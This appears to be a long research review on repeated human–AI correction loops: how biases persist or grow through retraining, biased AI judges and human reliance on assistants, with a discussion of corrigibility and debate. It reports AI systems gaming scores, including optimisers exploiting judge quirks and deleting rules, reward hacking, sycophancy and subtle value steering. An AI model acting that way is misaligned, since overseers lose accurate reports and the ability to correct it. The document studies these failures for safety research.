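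It is less settled how bad a stable point can be. Perdomo and colleagues show that when the loss is well behaved, weak feedback keeps every stable point close to the optimum. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily far from the optimum, and for some feedback strengths retraining converges to the point with the largest error. Proving that a loop converges is therefore not very reassuring without a bound on how far from the target it ends up.

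### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from examples produced by the previous one. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses how a language changes as it passes down such a chain. Every learner starts with the same prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before hearing any examples. They then update these probabilities using the examples and Bayes' rule. If each learner picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior, whatever language it began with.

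Suppose two languages, A and B, agree about half of all objects. Each learner hears one example, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior probability of A is 60%. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give a 63% probability that the third learner after the first speaks A if the first spoke A, and 56% if the first spoke B. Both probabilities get closer to 60% as more learners follow.

Griffiths and Kalish explain that the starting language is a single piece of information, while the prior affects every learner. Similarly, the initial tilt enters the recursion once and then fades, while the overseers' bias and the assistant's constant lean enter the target in every round. But learners who copy perfectly keep the starting language forever, just as the model keeps its tilt when λρ is 1.

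The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. In the example, the chain then ends with A 95% of the time for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a weak preference for A has the same result as a strong one. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) similarly shows that transmission can magnify weak biases into strong regularities. The recursion can also magnify a constant lean, but only in proportion to its size, so halving every constant lean halves the final tilt.

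So it matters whether language models behave more like samplers or maximisers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to find out. Most models responded consistently to Chandak and colleagues' clinical dilemmas, which looks more like maximising, though each model was tested on its own and not in a chain.

Real chains also contain different kinds of learners. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites earlier work by Navarro and colleagues, which found that stronger biases dominate when learners with different biases share a chain. If that held for oversight, a strongly biased assistant could influence the final result more than we would expect from its average weight in the verdict.

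None of this requires learners to follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners trained by gradient-based optimisation, the method used to train neural networks. It also cites an experiment in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, the learners' prior had led the chains to a rising straight line, regardless of what the first person had seen. Another experiment showed that the need to communicate can limit a prior's influence. Chains that only had to pass a language on produced degenerate languages, while chains that also had to communicate with it produced structured ones.

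Contact with the outside world can change the endpoint too. A 2014 article co-written by Daniel Navarro, listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, revisited the claim that only the learners' biases matter in the long run. If a language also carries assumptions about which events are common, the chain settles at a point that depends on both the world and the prior. For correction, this suggests that evidence from outside the loop has to arrive in every round, because the effect of a single careful check at the start would fade, as the first learner's language does.

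### Evidence counted twice

In the recursion, overseers never become more certain. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a loop in which they do. One AI adviser and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person takes a new noisy measurement and combines it with the adviser's estimate, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain. The adviser learns about the quantity only from the people, whose estimates it combines and sends back.

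The people treat the adviser as an independent source, but its estimate already contains theirs. Each person therefore counts their own earlier view again as new evidence, and the adviser learns from the result. Whether this is harmless depends on the number of people, how much the adviser trusts each person (u) and how much each person trusts the adviser (v). A trust of 0.1 means treating the other's estimate as a tenth as certain as it claims to be. If

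number of people × u × v > 1,

the group converges on a false value with probability 1. At or below 1, it converges on the truth.

With 100 people, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the limit. With a trust of 0.2, the product is 4, and the group's confidence eventually doubles every round. It grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds, while each person gains only ten new measurements. The new evidence soon has almost no influence, and the group stays near an estimate that early chance errors helped to determine.

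This failure differs from a tilt that survives correction. Neither the people nor the adviser in Qiu and colleagues' model is biased, so the false belief they reach could lie in either direction. The model's threshold resembles λρ = 1 but is easier to cross, because the number of people multiplies the effect of their trust. In the recursion, by contrast, adding overseers with the same reliance changes nothing. If overseers also took the AI's growing confidence as evidence, a loop with λρ well below 1 could still stop responding to good information.

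The result depends on the model's assumptions. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each individual as a group grows, which would limit the product. They also mention fact-checking and sources of AI ability other than people, but leave open how these interact with the loop. An overseer who knew that the adviser's view included their own could give it less weight.

Language models, at least small ones, don't reliably make that discount. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on invented reports, some of which only passed on an earlier report, with prompts that stated where each came from. After eight repetitions with no new evidence, models with ordinary training had shifted their estimates by enough that 50% would become about 73% to 75%. Training on matched examples that differed only in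 repetition reduced the shift by about 90%. This solution needs a record of each report's source, but an overseer's verdict doesn't show how much of it came from the assistant.

### What the recursion leaves out

A real model has tilts on many values, and an average can hide the worst of them. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the assistant shares 20% of the model's tilt on frankness with patients but all of its tilt on longer treatment. The average ρ is 0.6, so λρ is 0.48 and help looks worthwhile. With a threshold of 0.5 points, correction stalls at 0.6 points on frankness but at 2.5 on longer treatment, which is worse than the 2 points overseers reach without help. Training on one value may also shift another, which a single number can't represent.

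Reliance can also change from round to round. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that matches its user well earns trust and is used more, and its growing influence then ties the user to the preferences it learned earlier. The paper also warns that a sycophantic assistant, which tells users what they want to hear, can hide the gap that would have prompted them to correct it. This would raise d in the recursion. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, trust rose with the AI's confidence, so a confident model's reports came back to it more often, whether or not they were right.

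Rising reliance can undo earlier progress. Suppose the assistant has a ρ of 0.8 and a constant lean of 3 points, and λ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 as the overseers grow used to it. The model's tilt falls from 10 to 4.0 in four rounds, which would look like success. It then rises to 5.3 by the seventh round and heads for a resting point of 9.6. The assistant's ρ and constant lean haven't changed. The model's tilt rises because the overseers rely on the assistant more, and the assistant's tilt rises with it.

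The recursion also understates how far training can move the model. It moves the model part of the way to the overseers' target and never past it. Preference training can move the model past that target because it pushes towards higher scores, and only the penalty for moving far from the starting point limits it. At its optimum, training multiplies the model's starting odds of recommending longer treatment by e^(score difference ÷ penalty strength). Verdicts that split 60–40 produce a score difference of 0.41, so a model that starts at 50% would end at 60% with a penalty strength of 1, but at 98% with a strength of 0.1.

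Evenly split verdicts cause the opposite problem, because they give both options the same score and so leave a model that starts at 60% at 60%. To bring it to 50% with a penalty strength of 1, overseers would have to favour comfort care in 60% of their comparisons. They would do that only if they had noticed the tilt across many cases and were compensating for it.

Strong optimisation also changes what the threshold d means. In the recursion, a tilt too small to notice stays the same, but if unnoticed faults raise the score slightly, training will increase them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a customer-service chatbot that learns to apologise even when apologies are unhelpful, because users keep approving of them. Similarly, if answers that recommend longer treatment seem slightly more thorough, a model that began with no tilt could acquire one, and overseers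 would start correcting it only when it exceeded d/(1 − λρ).

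## What experiments with repeated loops have found

The loops in the worked model used invented numbers. Researchers have run experiments with real loops, but each experiment lacked at least one of four parts: a biased model under review, an AI assistant, human overseers, and retraining over several rounds. Each experiment can therefore test only part of the recursion, and one found that a bias grew in a way the recursion doesn't include.

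### Models that learn from their own outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models learn from their predecessors. They trained a trait into a model, trained the next model on its outputs, and repeated the cycle, in some runs 20 times. The loop included no AI assistant or human, and no step was meant to correct anything.

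The seven traits were much more blatant than a slight bias. They included sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about humans, a superstitious faith in luck, and a mystical "bliss" that led one model to assure a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

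One set of runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Each new model started from the original one, so only the predecessor's answers could carry the trait forward. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and the few cases of amplification were fragile. In a run that started with 24 examples of superstitious answers, later models grew more superstitious, but with 26 examples the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of an amplifying run used the same first model with different random seeds, and none reproduced the amplification.

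Training on free-form documents, a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on web text, gave similar results. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait.

Roe and colleagues explain that copying loses information. Nothing pushes a fresh model that imitates its predecessor's outputs to show more of the trait than they contain, and it usually picks up a little less. This is reassuring about blatant traits but less so about slight biases, because a score that drifted upward by ten points in every run would not have counted as amplification, and each score is based on only 12 questions.

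With preference training, the bliss and luck scores instead kept rising under a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The team used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In these runs, the chosen answers always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and each cycle continued from the previous model's weights.

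The growth mostly vanished when each cycle restarted from the original model instead. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in every cycle, but its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

Restarting matters because the effect of biased verdicts can otherwise compound from round to round. In the earlier example with a penalty strength of 1, training on verdicts that favour longer treatment in 60% of comparisons raises a balanced model's chance of recommending it from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the next round starts from the resulting model and penalises only the distance from it, the same verdicts multiply the odds by 1.5 again. The model reaches 69% after two rounds, 77% after three and 98% after ten. If every round restarts from the balanced model, each round ends at 60%.

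Amplification often damaged the models. In one fine-tuning run, the most superstitious model produced little except lucky emojis, which any overseer would notice. Continual preference training partly avoided this damage. GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. A model that went from giving one end-of-life recommendation 60% of the time to giving it 80% of the time might show no such damage, since both that recommendation and the alternative are ordinary medical advice.

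Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers. They acknowledge that real overseers might turn against a trait as it became stronger. How much a tilt would grow in practice therefore depends on whether overseers keep favoring it as it strengthens.

### When better answers carry the bias

Raters' preferences can keep reinforcing a model's bias even if the raters are unbiased. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a model whose better answers also contained a bias. Its loop retrained the model on labels from an AI judge instead of human raters, and people only checked those labels.

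The researchers deliberately trained the model to link bias with quality. The bias was the needless mention of "AI", a convenient stand-in for something subtler because it would be easy to count in any setting. When a prompt contained "can you", the model was about equally likely to give a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people followed the same procedure, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

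When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" in 79.4% of cases, but the reward model scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. The reward model had learned from comparisons that recorded only which answer was better, so its training data did not identify quality as the reason for each preference. Training on the reward model's scores raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00.

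The bias grew because training rewarded it along with the quality that the raters wanted. The recursion would have predicted a resting point of zero or below, since the raters did not lean towards the bias and had no tilted assistant. The end-of-life model could acquire a tilt in the same way if, as suggested earlier, its answers seem more thorough when they recommend longer treatment.

An independent assistant would not prevent this either. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. The reward models still selected more answers with the word as the number of candidates grew, because those answers were better. Lowering ρ removes only the bias that the assistant shares with the model, so a bias that accompanies real quality would remain.

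The increase in biased answers depended on the strength of the link. Choosing the best of 16 candidates raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than the other answers, but didn't raise it when the two kinds were equally good. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They found that the biased comparisons could also affect models without the link, though less strongly. The share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

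They also tested repeating the correction. In each round, they took the best model so far, collected rankings of its answers to 2,560 new prompts, and added the resulting comparisons to the existing ones. They trained a new reward model on the combined data and used it to train the initial model again. In rounds two and three, the bias grew about as fast as in round one. It grew more slowly in round four, and by round five the retraining had largely suppressed the growth.

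This happened because almost every new answer by then contained "AI", so most new pairs had the word on both sides and did not train the reward model to favour it. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. If a bias levelled off at 70% of answers, many pairs would still have the favoured feature on only one side, so the same correction might be much weaker.

Restarting from the initial model didn't stop the bias from growing in the early rounds of Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Their initial model already linked the bias with quality, and one round of training took the bias to 1.00. This doesn't conflict with the results of Roe and colleagues, because the traits they studied grew by accumulating in the weights from cycle to cycle, and restarting clears that accumulation.

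### Optimisers attached to biased AI judges

A biased judge makes the problem worse, because an optimiser can find and exploit the bias. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports several months of experience with automated loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. In these loops, one language model rewrites a system's instructions, another helps to score the results, and the software keeps the changes that improve the score. The loops don't change any model weights. People supplied many of the reference labels and audited some results, but no overseer judged every round.

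One AI judge compared the system's explanations with a reference explanation and gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the system begin every explanation with a block of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's ability to find faulty clauses didn't change, so the pass rate alone gave a false impression of large improvement.

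In another case, a software fault had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge scored this as a mistake, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. The loop turned a labelling error that would otherwise have produced one wrong score into a permanent loss of ability.

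In another case, Wahi was using an optimiser to tune an AI judge to match reference ratings of code. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge's replies contained no usable ratings and the software gave everything a default 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores had been. The loop selected the broken version as the best, and only a human audit found the fault.

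Over four rounds of revisions to its scoring guide, the judge matched the reference ratings exactly in 42.6% to 46.3% of cases, no better than the 46.3% it started with. The only clear gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. On the 15 code directories used to tune it, the judge reached 80% agreement. Developers who tested an assistant only on the cases they had used to improve it could therefore greatly underestimate its errors.

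This report comes from one engineer, who ran each experiment once, on sets of 9 to 100 cases. A model had produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code directories. The percentages may not transfer to other systems, but the three incidents don't depend on precise measurement. They show that an optimiser can turn a judge's fixed quirk, or a single bad label, into a lasting change in the system it optimises.

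### People who learn from a biased AI

Both models and people can change in a correction loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants to study how people change.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53.1% to be more sad. After one round of training on those answers, an image-recognition network showed a much larger bias, classifying 65.3% of new arrays as more sad.

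The network amplified the bias because the human labels were noisy. If a network can't distinguish sad arrays from the others, and 53% of its training labels are "sad", it will be right most often by always answering "sad". The researchers tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels that both leaned 3 points towards "sad". The network's bias was 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it classified every array as sad when they were otherwise random.

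This matters for end-of-life advice because reasonable doctors disagree, and training doesn't distinguish their disagreement from random errors in the labels. As in the chains of learners, a model that always gives its most probable recommendation could turn a slight preference in the labels into nearly uniform advice.

Next, a new group judged the faces with the trained network. They answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two disagreed, participants switched 32.7% of the time. More importantly, their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, rose from 49.9% "sad" before the interaction to an average of 56.3% during it, and reached 61.4% in the final block. The average increase was 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which psychologists consider large.

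On the reliance scale, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.4 on average and 0.75 in the last block, assuming the network still answered "sad" for 65.3% of the arrays. By the last block, then, the participants' independent judgement had moved most of the way to the network's. The recursion treats λ and the overseers' own bias, h, as fixed, but in this experiment contact with the AI changed people's unaided answers over time.

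When human judges replaced the network, the share of participants' initial answers that were "sad" rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%, not a significant change. The network's stronger bias explained part of the difference between human and AI influence, but participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. When they disagreed with the AI but believed it was a person, they changed their answers 16.8% of the time, about half as often as when they knew it was an AI.

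Glickman and Sharot also measured the effect of an accurate AI. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure, while another overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average.

| AI that people worked with | Change from their unaided estimates | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Bias towards the right rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points | 0.28 |
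| Accurate | Average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points | 0.32 |
| Biased, longer experiment | Bias rose by 5.0 points | 0.72 |
| Accurate, longer experiment | Average error fell by 3.6 points | 0.64 |

The same learning that spreads an AI's bias can therefore spread its accuracy. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were about equal. They also adopted a much smaller fraction of the bias than in the faces task. In the shorter experiment, a shift of 2 points towards an algorithm that was 25 points off corresponds to a λ of about 0.08. The tasks differ in many ways, so it's unclear whether people resisted the bias because it was so large.

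Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a snowball effect, but they trained the network only once and never retrained it on the second group's more biased answers. It is therefore unknown whether the bias would have kept growing in a second round. Nobody in the experiment was trying to correct the network.

People may also follow some biased recommendations more readily than others. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people in four experiments to choose traits that matched their first impressions of strangers' faces. AI recommendations that followed gender stereotypes strengthened people's existing bias, and those that opposed them reversed it. The stereotypical recommendations had more influence, but explanations by GPT-3.5 made the opposing ones more persuasive.

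If this held for medical advice, λ would be higher for an assistant that shared its overseers' bias than for one biased the other way. An assistant would then reinforce the overseers' bias more easily than it would remove it. Like the experiment with faces, Allan and colleagues' experiment involved people and a biased assistant, but it didn't feed the people's choices back into a model.

### Simulated people and real chat logs

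Researchers can run many more rounds if they simulate the people. In addition to their mathematical model, Qiu and colleagues built a loop in which 100 AI agents played people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline benefits future generations. In each round, an AI adviser read all the agents' opinions and gave them a combined view. Each agent then updated its opinion according to how much it had been told to trust the adviser.

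Opinions converged on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. This pattern held across eight runs.

The simulation included no real people or retraining. All 100 agents and the adviser were the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, so the shared direction might come from that model's own tendencies. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, whereas real people would have other sources. The result shows that a loop can move far from its starting average without anyone intending it, but it provides little evidence of how often real groups would do so.

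*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to classify digits from simulated feedback, and the quality of that feedback depended on the model. Over ten rounds, the model's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.57 and the feedback also got worse. A version that corrected its errors by looking up records with known origins stayed stable and finished at 0.946. Adding more varied models did not help, and accuracy finished at 0.54. This fits the earlier argument that a loop needs correct information from outside in every round, although the mistakes here were ordinary errors rather than a consistent bias.

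Huang and colleagues ran a simulated loop for three rounds, and the models they had trained to discount repeated evidence drifted less in every comparison. The simulated people followed a formula, so the experiment tested how well the models resisted repetition but not whether real overseers would produce that repetition.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If people learn from ChatGPT, and OpenAI trains each new version partly on what people say, diversity might fall faster whenever a new version is released.

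The results were mixed. On the main measure, diversity declined among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data, which supports the idea of a loop. All six versions of an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users individually found a negative effect, but only two of these effects were statistically significant. The effect on the main measure was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

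Other things may have changed at the same time as the model. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments with people. The measure also doesn't directly capture a shift in users' values. Users could all move 10 points towards the same value while discussing as many different topics as before, or discuss fewer topics without any change in their values.

### The experiment that is still missing

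As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the full loop, in which people use an AI assistant to correct a biased model over several rounds of retraining.

| Experiment | Tilted model under review | AI assistant | Human judges | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hahm and colleagues | Yes | No, an AI judge alone | Only to check labels | Yes |
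| Wahi | Not planted | No, an AI judge alone | Labels and audits | Instructions only |
| Glickman and Sharot | No | Yes | Yes | One training only |
| Allan and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | No | Yes | Simulated | No |

The gap exists partly because much of the research on repeated improvement aims to remove the human. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation, because expert labels are expensive and may stop being informative as models improve. Studies of assisted oversight do include the human, but they usually stop at the human's verdict. Recchia and colleagues suggest training models on the methods of their most successful judges but haven't tried it.

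The missing experiment would need a bias of known size. Researchers could choose end-of-life cases on which a large panel of clinicians, working without AI, split about evenly. They could then train a model to recommend longer treatment in 60% of them. This would give researchers a fixed reference point for measuring every later model, though it wouldn't settle what the right split is in medicine.

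Several versions of the loop would then start from this same model:

| Help for the overseers | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of the overseers' own bias |
| The current model, updated every round | A shared tilt that shrinks as the model improves |
| The original tilted model, never updated | A constant lean in the assistant |
| An assistant without the planted tilt | The benefit of help without a shared tilt |
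| No overseers, but the same amount of retraining | Changes caused by the extra training itself |

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) shows why the last version matters. Language models revised their projects over three rounds using feedback from AI graders. When four of the models received the same additional resources without any rounds or feedback, their scores were within three percentage points of what they had achieved with feedback, so the scores from the revised projects were not enough to show that the feedback worked. Feedback from weaker models sometimes lowered the scores of stronger ones. In a correction loop, a falling tilt might likewise reflect retraining in general and not the overseers' work.

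The experiment would also have to run for several rounds. In the worked model, the first round gave the same result whether or not developers updated the assistant. After six rounds with the same settings (λ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8), the model predicts a tilt of 1.6 points with an updated assistant and 4.9 with the original one. Hahm and colleagues' results also suggest running at least five rounds, since three would have shown only growth.

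Researchers would need to randomly assign half of the loops to continue training from the latest model and half to restart from the first one, because this choice made a large difference for Roe and colleagues. They would also randomly assign half to keep the same overseers and half to recruit new ones every round, which would show whether a bias builds up in people as it did with the faces. In each round, people who had never used the assistant should judge some of the cases, so that researchers can tell whether the overseers' own views have shifted.

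Results may also vary randomly between loops, so a single loop of each kind would prove little. Ten repeats of one of Roe and colleagues' runs gave different results from the original. Five repeats of each of the four versions that use overseers, with six rounds per repeat and 500 comparisons per round, would require 60,000 human judgements. At five minutes each, these would take 5,000 hours, not counting the random assignments or the separate checks. Shorter questions would reduce this time, but people may rely on an assistant differently when they can easily read the whole answer themselves.

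## Can a slightly tilted AI help to remove its own tilt?

No published experiment has run the full loop, so the case for relying on a slightly tilted assistant rests largely on argument. The most optimistic argument is in *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes and remain in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time.

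### Christiano's self-correction argument

Christiano argues that an AI system would ordinarily build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist or grow. A corrigible system would instead build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it can still predict that the overseer would want a better approximation. Christiano therefore thinks developers only have to get close enough. He calls the range of acceptable starting points a basin of attraction, meaning that systems starting anywhere inside it move towards the same end.

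He also argues that getting close enough is fairly easy. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of everything people value to predict that they want the off button to work or that they don't want to be lied to. He admits that the argument is informal and that corrigibility learned in training could fail.

In the end-of-life example, a corrigible assistant could suggest that overseers count its recommendations across 1,000 cases. It could suggest this without knowing that it had a tilt, because it would only need to predict that the overseers would want to find out whether it did.

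Asking the assistant about its own tilt is less useful. Suppose it estimates that 56% of the balanced cases should end in longer treatment, while the model under review recommends longer treatment in 60%. If overseers ask about the model, the assistant honestly reports an excess of 4 points instead of the actual 10. If they ask about the assistant itself, it honestly reports no tilt, because it compares its advice with its own 56% estimate.

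As in the worked model, repeated correction could still remove the whole tilt if the assistant's estimate improved as the model's advice improved, but not if the estimate stayed at 56%.

In an online discussion titled *Even the subproblem of ensuring that the AI's answers are informative or accurate is unsolved*, Christiano suggested asking an AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits to trying to change the user's beliefs, the user can object and it will stop. If it lies, further questions are likely to expose an inconsistency, unless it invents an elaborate set of consistent lies. The best reply to Christiano concerns an AI that is completely honest.

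In reply, a critic described an AI that would pass this test. It openly offers to explain the arguments for and against a moral view and answers every question truthfully. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its clear explanations make them very convincing. The user could question it at length, notice nothing wrong and still adopt a mistaken view.

The critic then asked whose preferences the AI should serve. Once a conversation has changed the user's mind, nothing pulls the AI back to the preferences they had before it. The current user's preferences do pull the AI back, but the AI can change them. Christiano chose the current user. He wants AI to influence people's values only in ways they would want, so that they do no worse than they would by reflecting without it. He agreed that preventing value drift and giving competent help with moral questions are open problems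 that corrigibility doesn't solve, though he considered them less urgent.

This exchange describes the end-of-life loop well. If overseers start at 50% and come to believe after a year with the assistant that 55% is right, a perfectly corrigible model will move to 55% and stay there. Such a shift is plausible, because Glickman and Sharot's participants changed their unaided answers after working with a biased AI. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires someone to work out what human values are.

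*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that overseers may have distorted values before any AI influences them. For example, they may prefer advisers who confirm their existing beliefs. For the overseer and the AI to reach the right values together, human values would need a basin of attraction of their own, and the essay leaves open whether they have one. One commenter thought they might, if the AI keeps looking for mistakes in its own reasoning and removes them faster than it adds new ones.

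Evidence on any of this is scarce. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

### Checking an answer and producing one

A less ambitious argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,517 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 37 × 41 works. The check is equally good whether or not the numbers came from a reliable source. An imperfect assistant can therefore be useful if overseers can confirm what it reports.

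Suppose 20 of 100 end-of-life analyses contain a misread test result, and overseers working alone find 5 of them. An assistant flags 12 of the 20, along with 10 analyses that are sound, and the overseers compare each flagged result with the patient's chart. If the assistant flags the errors they missed at the same rate as the errors they caught, it flags 9 of the 15 they missed, and they now find 14 in total. The false alarms take time to check but do not lead to wrong verdicts, because the overseers can see from the chart that those results were read correctly.

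An overseer has no equivalent of the chart for checking the recommendation itself. To check whether the man on the ventilator should have ten more days of treatment, the overseer has to weigh the man's chance of survival against his distress and his stated wish. The model's recommendation required the same weighing, so checking it is no easier than producing it.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture even if they can't state the rule they use. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Dividing such a task into parts helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole.

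In the ventilator case, dividing the task would help overseers remove factual mistakes, but the tilt is in how much weight each fact is given, which they would still have to decide.

Checkers can also be too lenient when a question has a known answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, which accounted for at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats. The AI overseers in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment had the opposite problem, so AI checkers can err in either direction.

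An assistant can still check whether value judgements are consistent, which doesn't require a correct answer. Suppose the model follows patients' stated wishes in 90% of cases where they wanted treatment but in only 70% where they wanted comfort care. An assistant could discover this by sorting thousands of answers, and overseers could confirm it by recounting a sample. The overseers would still have to decide whether the difference was justified, for instance because a patient who dies can't change their mind.

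### Debate between two AI systems

Debate replaces the single assistant with two equally capable AI systems that argue over the answer to a question, while a human or a weaker model judges which side is correct (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. When developers use debate for training, they reward the systems for winning.

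Unlike a single assistant, a debater has an opponent with a reason to reveal what it leaves out. If one debater argues for ten more days of ventilation and omits the patient's wish, the other can win by quoting it. Suppose an honest account gives the first debater a 50% chance of winning. Omitting the wish raises this to 60% if the opponent doesn't mention it, but lowers it to 40% if the opponent does. The omission therefore improves the first debater's chances only if the opponent overlooks it more than half of the time.

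The method relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than making it convincing. Two recent experiments tested whether debates help people judge factual claims. Carro and colleagues asked people recruited online about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

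In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The participants could question two copies of GPT-4o, which argued opposite sides and had access to relevant sources. Both studies also tested a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned side.

| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
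|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, while the single adviser did not. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started with lower accuracy, so its final lead of about 9 points measures the benefit better than its 16-point gain. A single adviser was most dangerous when it argued for a false answer against someone who had been right. Rahman and colleagues found that people in those sessions kept their correct answer only 49.3% of the time.

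However, the single adviser in these experiments was a weak baseline, because it argued for the wrong side about half the time. The studies show that hearing two sides is better than hearing one side chosen without regard to the truth, but a debate might not beat an assistant that is usually right, such as Google DeepMind's fact-checker.

The debaters in both experiments were also instructed to argue for a side and were not trained on the judges' verdicts. The results therefore show the value of the debate format more than the effect of rewarding debaters for exposing each other.

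*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate in training, with a weaker AI model as the judge. It found less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task well) than with ordinary training on AI feedback. But the researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Word limits prevented this in their experiments, but also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers warn that results may differ on tasks involving value judgements.

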